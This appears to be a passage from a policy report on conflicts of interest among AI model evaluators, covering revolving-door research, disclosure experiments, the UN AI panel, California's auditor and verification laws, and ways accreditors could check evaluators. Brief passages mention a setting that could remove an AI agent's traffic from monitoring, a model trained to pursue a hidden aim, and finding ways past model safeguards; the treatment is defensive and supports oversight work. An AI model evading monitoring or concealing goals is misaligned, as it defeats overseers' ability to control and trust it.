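A federal employee who starts looking for work at a company, even just by sending a CV, must stop working on cases that affect the company. Senior officials must also tell their ethics office within three working days of starting to negotiate. A rule like this would cause a vetting body little disruption because it lasts only as long as the talks or the review, but it can't stop an evaluator from privately hoping for an offer next year.

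Cooling-off periods are meant to make such hopes less valuable. Under US law, a senior official who leaves an agency may not contact it on anyone else's behalf for a year. Robert Khuzami, a former SEC enforcement chief, came under this ban when he joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. But he could still advise the firm's clients behind the scenes, according to *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The SEC also requires former employees to file a notice if they represent clients before it within two years of leaving, according to The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*.

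Neither rule would do much to restrict an AI evaluator who left to train models for a developer, since that job involves no contact with the old agency. The rule for bank examiners suits this case better. A senior examiner who spent at least two of their last twelve months in government examining a particular bank may not take paid work there for a year after leaving. An equivalent rule would stop a METR employee who had worked inside Anthropic from joining Anthropic straight afterwards, but not from joining another employer.

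Cooling-off periods before service have a different drawback. An engineer who has spent two years away from frontier developers will have less to gain from pleasing a former employer, but may know little about how companies train their current models. The federal period of one year is probably about the longest that is practical in this field.

### Patent examiners who favoured later employers

The best evidence that future jobs can bias an official comes from the US patent office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave after a few years for law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

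Patent examiners granted between 12.6 and 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them. An examiner who would normally grant 60 out of 100 applications would grant about 68 to 71 of a future employer's. The comparison allows for some examiners being generous to everybody and some firms filing better applications. The patent office distributes applications more or less at random within each technical group, so examiners couldn't easily pick out a favourite firm's strongest ones.

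Perhaps the examiners simply admired certain firms and later went to work for them. Tabakovic and Wollmann found several patterns that fit better with a hope of getting hired:

- Examiners also granted 6.2 to 11 percent more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their later employer. These were firms they might have wanted to join.
- The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
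- Examiners who later left favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office didn't.

The favoured patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often, which suggests that examiners had lowered their standards. Tabakovic and Wollmann say that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern as a secret deal.

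Supervisors had to approve junior examiners' decisions, but they were busy and had output targets, so they mostly signed without checking closely. Correspondence between an examiner and a firm had both names on the front, so the examiner could be sure the firm would know who had been generous.

### Enforcement lawyers who got tougher

A study of the SEC's lawyers found almost the opposite. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers later left for private law firms. If those lawyers had been trying to please future employers, their cases should have ended more leniently.

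The study measured toughness by how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. Lawyers who later left for firms that often defended clients against the SEC were tougher on all three measures. The table compares lawyers whose later firm was at the 75th percentile for such work with those whose firm was at the median.

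| Measure of toughness | Difference |
|---|---|
| Money collected | 28% more |
| Likelihood of criminal proceedings | 6.8% higher |
| Likelihood of charging the chief executive | 7.4% higher |

A lawyer who wins hard cases demonstrates skill to future employers. The best lawyers may also have been tougher and more likely to receive offers, though the results held when the researchers accounted for education, experience and each lawyer's likelihood of leaving. But some outcomes were weaker when the lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or later joined firms with many former SEC staff.

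deHaan and colleagues could study only cases that the SEC had decided to bring in court. A lawyer who did a favour by dropping an investigation would not appear in their data. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at POGO, told The New York Times that his group had found contact between current and former SEC staff long before any case reached that stage. POGO's *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013) describes former staff helping companies to influence new rules, resist investigations and win exemptions. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on whether departing staff had weakened the SEC to be inconclusive.

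The patent and SEC findings can both be true because they concern different questions. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether examiners favoured the particular firms that later hired them, while deHaan and colleagues tested whether lawyers who left were tougher in general. An AI evaluator might likewise work hard to build a reputation and still go easy on one developer. Credit-rating analysts showed both effects in research that Tabakovic and Wollmann cite. They gave slightly higher ratings to companies they later joined, and in one study the analysts who made such moves were more accurate overall.

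AI vetting looks more like the patent office than the SEC in one important way. The SEC's lawyers mostly went to firms that defend companies, and those firms may gain work from tough enforcement. An AI evaluator's most likely private employer is the developer whose model is being tested, which loses money if the evaluator delays a release. This is a good reason to bar evaluators for a year from working for developers they have examined. Barring them from the whole industry would be harder to justify. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that cooling-off periods can deter talented people from joining an agency, and that the prospect of a private job may make examiners work harder.

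The SEC study also looked at lawyers who had come from private firms. In a smaller sample of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, they were neither tougher nor softer than their colleagues. This is mildly encouraging for a vetting body that wants to hire from developers, but few of those lawyers would have arrived with shares in the companies they were prosecuting or friends still working there.

### How disclosure can make advice worse

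Disclosure is less demanding than any other rule, because nobody has to sell assets or recuse themselves. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, notes that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In its experiment, volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had looked at the jar up close suggested a figure. The researchers paid some advisers more when the volunteer's estimate was accurate and others when it was high. Some volunteers learned that their adviser wanted a high estimate, and others didn't.

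| How the adviser earned more | Adviser's average suggestion | Volunteer's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | About $16 | About $14 |
| High estimate, volunteer not told | About $20 | About $17 |
| High estimate, volunteer told | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure led the advisers to raise their suggestions by about another $4. Volunteers trusted the advice less once they knew about the conflict, but not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration, so their estimates got slightly worse. According to Cain and colleagues, some advisers aimed higher because they expected the volunteers to mark down whatever they said, and some also felt that a fair warning had given them moral permission to exaggerate.

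A follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), found support for both explanations. It also found that showing people biased advice directly beside unbiased advice was a partial remedy. A vetting body could similarly publish the findings of an evaluator with a conflict of interest next to those of an evaluator without one.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, for instance when people can learn from feedback or punish a bad adviser. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy study advisers who care about their reputations and suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Such competition offers little reassurance when an AI evaluator's client is the developer.

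Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the more encouraging experiments on disclosure apply to professions like medicine. They argue that disclosure worked best when the experiment made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was deliberately lying. A doctor or an AI evaluator with a conflict is more likely to believe what they say. However, an evaluator has a career to protect and will have expert readers, unlike a participant in a half-hour experiment with a jar of coins.

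Disclosure may do more good before anyone gives advice, by discouraging advisers from accepting conflicts of interest. In experiments that Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers who could turn down a conflict tended to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. A public register of evaluators' shares might therefore lead some evaluators to sell theirs.

### The dispute over the UN's scientific panel

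The United Nations has relied heavily on disclosure for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. They review existing research for governments and don't test models or make rules. Their chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

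Some members of the UN's AI panel work for AI developers. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* lists Joelle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at Microsoft. Altogether, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

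In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an article in the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the article, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. A tie to a company's investor is weaker than a job at the company. A researcher whose institute takes money from an early backer of Anthropic gains nothing directly when Anthropic does well, but may hesitate to embarrass the donor.

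The UN says it manages such ties. Members serve as individuals and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, adds that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal. However, recusal is hard to apply to a report on all of AI. A DeepMind employee could stay out of a passage about DeepMind, but most of the report's conclusions affect the company somehow.

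Outsiders can't judge how well these safeguards work. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticized the panel's July preliminary report for omitting declarations of members' interests. The report listed the panel's funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not the amounts or conditions of their contributions. Tucker and colleagues said this was not evidence of capture, but they want the panel to publish each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts, and to set up a standing committee that can order recusals.

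They also criticised the panel for leaving its independence from governments undefined. Member states appoint the members, and the UN times the reports for a diplomatic meeting. Governments approve the summaries of the main UN climate science reports line by line, and Tucker and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI panel would face anything similar. The UN says the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. That promise is useful, but governments would find a written procedure harder to ignore.

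The gap goes back to the negotiations. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some say over how the panel ran, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides settled on a vague resolution with no rules of procedure. The chairs and up to three vice-chairs must therefore write, apply and obey the panel's conflict-of-interest rules.

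Checking one appointment at a time can also miss how an expert's roles affect one another. Bengio sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute. The fund awarded up to £697,756 to a project he leads at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. The British government says the board does not help choose grants, and Kahl accuses nobody of wrongdoing. But Bengio also belongs to the EU's scientific panel, whose members may help examine models. Kahl found no evidence that any institution considers an expert's roles together. An appointing body could at least ask candidates to list all their posts and grants, and check those relevant to its work.

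### Paying evaluators enough to stay

Strict rules work only if enough people will still take the job. After two years, a patent examiner typically earns between about $75,000 and $104,000, including bonuses, while a lawyer at a patent firm can start at up to $160,000, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann. They consider this gap one of the main reasons examiners leave. The gap in AI is much wider. Ordinary federal salaries are capped below $200,000, whereas leading developers were advertising research jobs in 2025 for more than $300,000, not counting shares.

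SCSP's *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a draft from a US think tank, compares several ways to staff a government AI office. Permanent employees would have fewer conflicts of interest than fellows on loan from companies and universities, but they would cost more and be less up to date. With fellows on staff, companies might refuse to submit their systems if a fellow from a competitor could see them. The draft also suggests a federally funded research centre, a private organisation that works mainly for the government. The centre could offer lasting jobs outside the civil service but might struggle to attract the best people.

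The scholarships that Nguyen and colleagues propose follow the example of the US intelligence agencies, which can't match private salaries either. A student who started a two-year master's degree in 2027 would be available in 2029. Many of these recruits would never have worked for a developer, so they would have no shares or former colleagues to protect. They could still leave for a developer after completing their required service.

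The two revolving-door studies suggest that a separate career in evaluation, which Nguyen and colleagues also propose, could give evaluators less reason to please developers. Patent examiners were generous to the kind of firm they hoped to join, and SEC lawyers were tough when their next employers valued skill in enforcement. If insurers, banks, universities and rival evaluation groups also hired AI evaluators, evaluators could advance their careers by finding problems.

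### Five candidates under three rules

Suppose a vetting body has to examine new models from two competing developers, Alder and Birch. Five people apply to do the work:

- An engineer left Alder six months ago and still owns some of its shares. She knows how developers train their models.
- An engineer on loan from Alder, which still pays his salary, specialises in monitoring AI agents.
- A government scientist tests models for help with biological weapons.
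- An academic is skilled at drawing out a model's hidden abilities. Alder donates the computing power for his laboratory.
- A security specialist breaks into computer systems for a living. Her husband is a director of Alder and owns shares in it.

Strict exclusion bars anyone with a current or recent tie to any developer. Recusal bars people only from cases where they have a conflict. Disclosure lets everyone take part as long as they declare their ties.

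| Candidate | Strict exclusion | Recusal: Alder's model | Recusal: Birch's model | Disclosure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former Alder engineer | Out | Out | In, once she sells her shares | In |
| Engineer on loan from Alder | Out | Out | Out, because Alder competes with Birch | In |
| Government scientist | In | In | In | In |
| Academic | Out | Out | In | In |
| Director's wife | Out | Out | Out, because bad news for Birch could help Alder's shares | In |
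| **Number who can take part** | **1** | **1** | **3** | **5** |

Strict exclusion leaves only one person, a biologist, to examine both models, including safeguards and training methods she has never studied. She may have a conflict too. If her minister is trying to persuade Alder to build a data centre in the country, a rule that also covered political pressure would exclude her and leave no one to examine the models.

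Requiring only disclosure lets the body keep all its expertise. But readers would have to decide how much to trust a finding about Alder from a man on Alder's payroll, and the coin experiment suggests they would trust it too much.

Recusal leaves a workable team for Birch's model but not for Alder's, because four of the five people have ties to Alder. The body could partly fix this by recruiting former Birch staff, who could examine Alder's model once they had sold their shares. It could also buy computing power for the academic so he no longer needs Alder's. The former Alder engineer could explain the company's systems to her colleagues now and make findings about those systems after another six months. The engineer on loan could build testing tools if someone else checked them.

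The security specialist's conflict is harder to resolve because it will last as long as her husband sits on Alder's board. The vetting body would have to find another security specialist or, if there were none, have an outsider repeat her tests. METR faced a milder version of this problem with its investigator who is married to Paul Christiano.

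## Who should approve and inspect the evaluators?

A ban on owning a developer's shares has little effect unless somebody checks what evaluators own. Somebody also has to judge whether an evaluator is competent and whether its reports are reliable. In many industries, an accreditor does this job by approving laboratories and inspectors and continuing to check them. In September 2026, California enacted two laws that give a state agency part of this job for AI.

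### How accreditation works elsewhere

A laboratory that wants to test bicycle helmets, for example, applies to an accreditor. The accreditor sends specialists to read the laboratory's procedures, question its staff and watch them run a test. If the specialists are satisfied, the accreditor approves the laboratory for those particular tests and reinspects it regularly.

Each EU country has one national accreditor. The United States has several, including a programme at NIST, the agency that also houses the government's AI testing centre. Teams from other countries' accreditors review each accreditor by visiting, watching an assessment and reporting on it. Accreditors that pass this review recognise each other's approvals, so one that approved weak laboratories to help its own country's exporters could lose that recognition.

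Four international standards contain most of the rules on impartiality:

| Standard | Who follows it | Main rules on impartiality |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors | They may not do the kind of work they accredit or sell advice on it. No single interest group may dominate their oversight. |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | They may not let commercial or financial pressure affect results. They must keep looking for risks to impartiality and reduce them. |
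| ISO/IEC 17020 (2012 edition) | Inspectors | A fully independent inspector may not design, make, supply, own or use what it inspects. In-house inspectors fall into separate categories. |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products and services | They may not make the products they certify or advise clients on them. Somebody who took no part in the evaluation must make the decision. |

None of these standards stops a client from choosing and paying its evaluator. ISO/IEC 17025 also applies to laboratories owned by the company whose products they test. OpenAI's own testing team could in principle seek accreditation, so readers couldn't conclude from the word "accredited" on a report that a third party had written it.

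In January 2025, Anthropic, a frontier developer, announced that an accredited certifier had found it compliant with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how companies manage AI. The certificate covers a company's procedures, not how dangerous its models are. Fourteen months later, METR found the setting that could remove an AI agent's traffic from Anthropic's monitoring.

### California's registry of AI auditors

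Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on September 9 (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). AB 1405 sets up a public registry of evaluators, whom it calls AI auditors (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency must open the registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

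A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. An audit of whether OpenAI follows its plan would therefore presumably count, but a test of whether a new model can help somebody make a weapon might not.

To register, an auditor describes its services, lists any accreditations it holds and submits its procedures, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The law sets no examination or minimum experience, and the agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. But registered auditors must follow these rules:

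- An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee from the audited company doesn't count as such a tie.
- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a safeguard it designed for the company.
- People conducting an audit may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the company while they are taking part.
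- Somebody who worked for the company in the previous 12 months may not take part if the job involved material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit.
- The team as a whole must have the skills the audit requires.

The rule on ties is broad enough to cover a marriage or donated computing power, but the agency will have to decide when such a tie impairs independence. The law also requires auditors to report any important gaps in their access. METR voluntarily disclosed which evidence it could and couldn't discuss in its work on Anthropic, and a covered audit would have to include similar information. However, the law requires the auditor to give its report only to the company, not to the public.

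Licensed accountants and accounting firms must register too, but the law treats them as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards. When the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates and reports back. The board had warned in 2025 that the bill could create overlapping regulators, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), and the exemption partly prevents this. Accountants have long dealt with conflicts of interest over fees and shares. But the accountancy board, which specialises in accounts, would also handle a complaint that an accounting firm had misjudged a model's safeguards.

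The agency may investigate an auditor when someone reports a violation. It can then remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General, but only after giving the auditor written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. The law doesn't require routine inspections, which is a serious weakness. The audited company knows a lot about how the audit went, but it has no reason to complain that the auditor was too lenient. The auditor's employees are more likely to report leniency, and the law forbids the auditor from silencing or punishing them for reporting violations.

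### How California will choose its IVOs

The other law, SB 813, creates a higher rank of evaluator, the independent verification organisation (IVO). The federal FRONTIER Act would license evaluators under the same name. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set out how it will designate IVOs and when it will suspend or remove them.

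Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they can assess a model's risks, employ people with enough technical expertise, and manage conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

The agency must also consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the company. A strict reading of those words could favour the wrong groups. METR, which takes no fee from Anthropic, might fail because its staff use Anthropic's equipment and offices, while a consulting firm that earned large fees from Anthropic might pass because it worked from its own office. The agency could avoid this by distinguishing access protected by contract or law from access the company can withdraw at will.

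An IVO can lose its designation for false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records or cybersecurity lapses. It can also lose it for conduct that casts doubt on its competence, which might include a series of wrong findings. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding. If it redacts part of that report, it must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

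California will approve IVOs under SB 813, but developers don't have to hire them. In Illinois, by contrast, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law in July 2026 that requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Fox-Sowell. The Illinois bill would have auditors disclose their conflicts of interest and name the people who did the work, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for California lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The analysis mentions no licence or registry, so auditors in Illinois apparently don't need official approval.

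California does have one new audit requirement in another law, SB 1119, which requires companion chatbot operators to undergo independent child safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The registry may first be used for these audits, which have little to do with the dangers of frontier models.

### What lawmakers removed from earlier drafts

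Both laws changed a great deal on their way through the legislature.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a job with the company after an audit | Barred for 12 months (AB 1405 in 2025) | Barred only during the audit |
| Having worked for the company before an audit | Barred for 12 months (AB 1405 in 2025) | Barred for 12 months, but only for people who worked on the subject of the audit |
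| Who approves IVOs | The Attorney General (SB 813 in 2025), then a seven-member commission (July 2026) | The Government Operations Agency |
| Industry's formal role | Two of the commission's seven seats | Engineers from competing AI companies sit on advisory working groups |
| State safety standards for AI | Two levels, which the commission would write | None |
| Effect of approval in court | A certified developer was presumed to have taken reasonable care (SB 813 in 2025) | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

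The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) explained that the 12-month employment bars were meant to prevent collusion. Under the enacted law, an engineer could finish auditing a developer on Friday and start negotiating for a job there on Monday. Allowing this looks like a mistake, because patent examiners favoured the firms that later hired them. The narrower bar on past employment is easier to defend. It lets a former OpenAI employee who worked on billing help audit the company's safeguards straight away, which matters when there are so few specialists.

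Removing the commission reduced the industry's formal power, because working groups can only advise. But the law sets no limit on how many company engineers may join them. The groups must also include AI safety experts, but need not include consumer or labour representatives. The July draft had given civil society and workers one commission seat each.

The weaker effect in court is probably an improvement. Under the earliest draft described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), certified developers would have had that legal presumption in lawsuits over injury or property damage, and so a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

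### Whether approval can come before standards

Business groups objected that California would be approving auditors before anyone had agreed on how to audit AI. The Business Software Alliance's *BSA Calls for Workable Risk-Based AI Rules in California* said the two bills "put the cart before the horse". In a letter to SB 813's author, the Business Software Alliance (2026) pointed out that applicants wouldn't need minimum experience, accreditation from a recognised body, or independently validated methods. It argued that a state title would lend credibility to organisations of very different quality.

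The California Chamber of Commerce and other groups had made an earlier version of this argument, opposing an auditing bill partly because AI auditors had no professional standards or oversight. The Assembly committee's analysis concluded that this gap was the main obstacle to requiring audits, and therefore a reason to build a framework. Oakland Privacy, which supported AB 1405 in 2025, argued that new markets attract people and that the state could help attract them.

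The objection to SB 813's criteria has merit, since an applicant that chooses its own tests can choose ones it is good at. The agency could fix this by requiring outside validation in its detailed criteria. But the business groups had also opposed the body that would have written the missing standards. The Chamber argued that seven commissioners couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI. The Business Software Alliance then welcomed the August amendments that removed the commission and its standards. It preferred international standards and risk assessments done by the companies themselves.

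The industry was divided over the bills. OpenAI, which the alliance lists as a member, supported both, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards compulsory audits. If she is right, California has a year or two to develop standards before its approvals matter much.

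### What the EU code requires of outside evaluators

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers the most advanced models. That part is more specific than the California laws about who is qualified to evaluate models. Members of an evaluation team might have a doctorate or equivalent experience in the risk they are studying, have developed a widely used test, or have worked for three years in a relevant field.

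Under the code, teams should also get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, past test results, and enough computing power to repeat their tests. For most risks, 20 business days is an appropriate minimum for testing. Outside evaluators must also follow strict security and confidentiality rules, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

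A developer that signs the code must use qualified independent evaluators as well as its own staff, unless its model is similar to models already found safe or it can't appoint anyone suitable. To use the second exception, it must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. This exception is realistic, but a developer could qualify for it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

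The developer also initially decides who is qualified, and no accreditor checks its choice. Charnock and colleagues criticise the code because it calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. An evaluator who thinks its access is inadequate therefore has to dispute this with the company that appointed it.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers can't tell from an evaluator's approval how thorough a particular audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. The evaluator needs stronger protection from conflicts of interest at each higher level.

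| Level | Length and access | Who audits | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access and some internal information | One evaluator or small team, with ordinary disclosure of conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internal workings, staff and unredacted safety cases | Accredited evaluators with cooling-off periods and several sources of income | $1 million or more |
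| AAL-3, high | Years; full access and authority to examine any concern | Several accredited evaluators, paid by someone other than the developer | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; also checks computer hardware | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, evaluators mostly accept what the company tells them, so they can find obvious dangerous abilities but not deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, they can expose carelessness and selective reporting. At AAL-3, they should catch most concealment, and at AAL-4, they should detect deception even by a company with great resources.

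In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that existing audits had reached AAL-1 at best. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and that the two highest levels might be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon. They were very uncertain about those dates and about the costs.

Both California laws let the audited company pay its evaluator, so an audit on those terms couldn't reach AAL-3, however good the evaluator was. METR's work at Anthropic has the outside funding and ongoing presence of AAL-3 but no legal authority to examine whatever METR wants, so it doesn't fully match any one level.

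### What an accreditor can check now

An accreditor can check an evaluator's ties fairly easily by reading its contracts, funding records and declarations of shares. It can also use test logs to check which version of a model the evaluator tested, how long the tests ran, and whether the report left out any failures. Competence is harder to judge, although past work and a practical examination provide some evidence.

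The hardest thing for an accreditor to check is whether an evaluator reached the right verdict. An accreditor can test a chemical laboratory with a sample whose contents it already knows, but it can't test an AI evaluator with a frontier model that everybody knows to be safe, because no such model exists.

Accreditors may concentrate on paperwork because it is easy to inspect, and evaluators may respond by improving their paperwork. It would help if accreditors approved evaluators for particular kinds of test and required them to claim no more than their tests show. For example, an evaluator might report that it found no evidence of a certain ability in three weeks of testing through an API. An accreditor can check that statement against the test logs, but could hardly use them to check a claim that the model is safe.

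Brundage and colleagues also want findings to include their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. NTIA recommended in 2024 that evaluators "show their work" where there are no agreed standards to follow, so that others can evaluate them. Heavy redaction makes this difficult, so an accreditor would need the right to read the full report.

### Repeating the tests

The most direct way to check a verdict is to have another team repeat some of the work. At AAL-2, evaluators rerun a sample of the developer's own tests to confirm that the developer ran them as described. An accreditor could likewise have a new team rerun some of the evaluators' tests, chosen at random, without seeing the original results. Researchers in Gujarat had engineering colleges repeat 20 percent of pollution readings. If repeating a fifth of an AAL-1 audit cost a fifth of the original price, it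 would add $60,000 to $120,000.

A second team repeating an evaluation would need the same model, settings and computing power as the first. Under California's AB 1405, registered auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, but the bill doesn't require developers to keep the model or let anyone else test it. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the models, computers and money were never more than partly independent. An accreditor that relied on a developer's goodwill for every repeat test would have a similar problem.

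Repeat tests can also reveal how much both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 12 ways past a model's safeguards, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first team found 6 of the 10 flaws on the second team's list, or 60 percent. If it found 60 percent of all the flaws, there are about 20:

total ≈ (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. It assumes that the teams worked independently and that every flaw was equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the number remaining is probably higher. Testers would also have to agree on when two attacks count as the same flaw.

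A single missed flaw is weak evidence that an evaluator is lenient, but a pattern would be stronger evidence. If an evaluator usually found 60 percent of known flaws but only 30 percent in models from its largest client, the accreditor would have good reason to investigate.

### Models with planted faults

An accreditor could also test evaluators on models with planted faults. Researchers at Anthropic did something similar in an experiment published in 2025, training a model to pursue a hidden aim and asking four teams to work out what it was. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had only API access and couldn't see the training data, failed. A fair test of an evaluator must therefore give it the access it would have in a real audit.

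Some of the test models should have no planted fault, because otherwise an evaluator could get a perfect score by reporting danger every time. The accreditor would also need to test evaluators on more than a few faults. An evaluator that finds 80 percent of planted faults has a 49 percent chance of missing at least one out of three, so withdrawing approval after one miss would be unreasonable.

An evaluator that knows it is being tested will take extra care, so an announced exercise measures its skill better than its honesty. To test for leniency, the accreditor would have to hide a planted fault in what looked like an ordinary audit. The developer would need to cooperate and keep the secret, though it might prefer a lenient evaluator to pass. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than those that arise naturally in training.

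Accreditors can also check evaluators' work against real incidents. If a model causes harm in a way that an evaluator examined and dismissed, the accreditor can review the logs to see whether the mistake was reasonable. The FRONTIER Act would go further and normally require the government to revoke the licence. But serious incidents should be rare, and this check is only possible after the harm has happened.

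### Who could do the inspecting

If the planned Standards Authority certified auditors, its founders (Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) would have influence over who could examine them. Existing accreditors don't have that conflict and know how to check an evaluator's ties and procedures. But they would need AI specialists to judge the technical work, and many of those specialists work for other evaluators. They might be too harsh on a competitor, or go easy on it because its staff would soon be assessing their own employer.

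Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees financial auditors. The non-profit could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They suggest that the AI evaluation field set up the accreditation programme itself, with several grades and separate endorsements for specialties. Established evaluators might then write requirements that suit themselves, so the non-profit would need the power to overrule them.

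Any accreditor could find it hard to punish an evaluator in such a small field. If only three groups could inspect alignment work, removing one would cut the supply by a third and might leave a developer with nobody to hire. An accreditor could impose a smaller penalty if it endorsed evaluators separately for each type of test. An evaluator that repeatedly missed planted faults in alignment tests could lose its endorsement for that work but continue testing whether models can help people make biological weapons.
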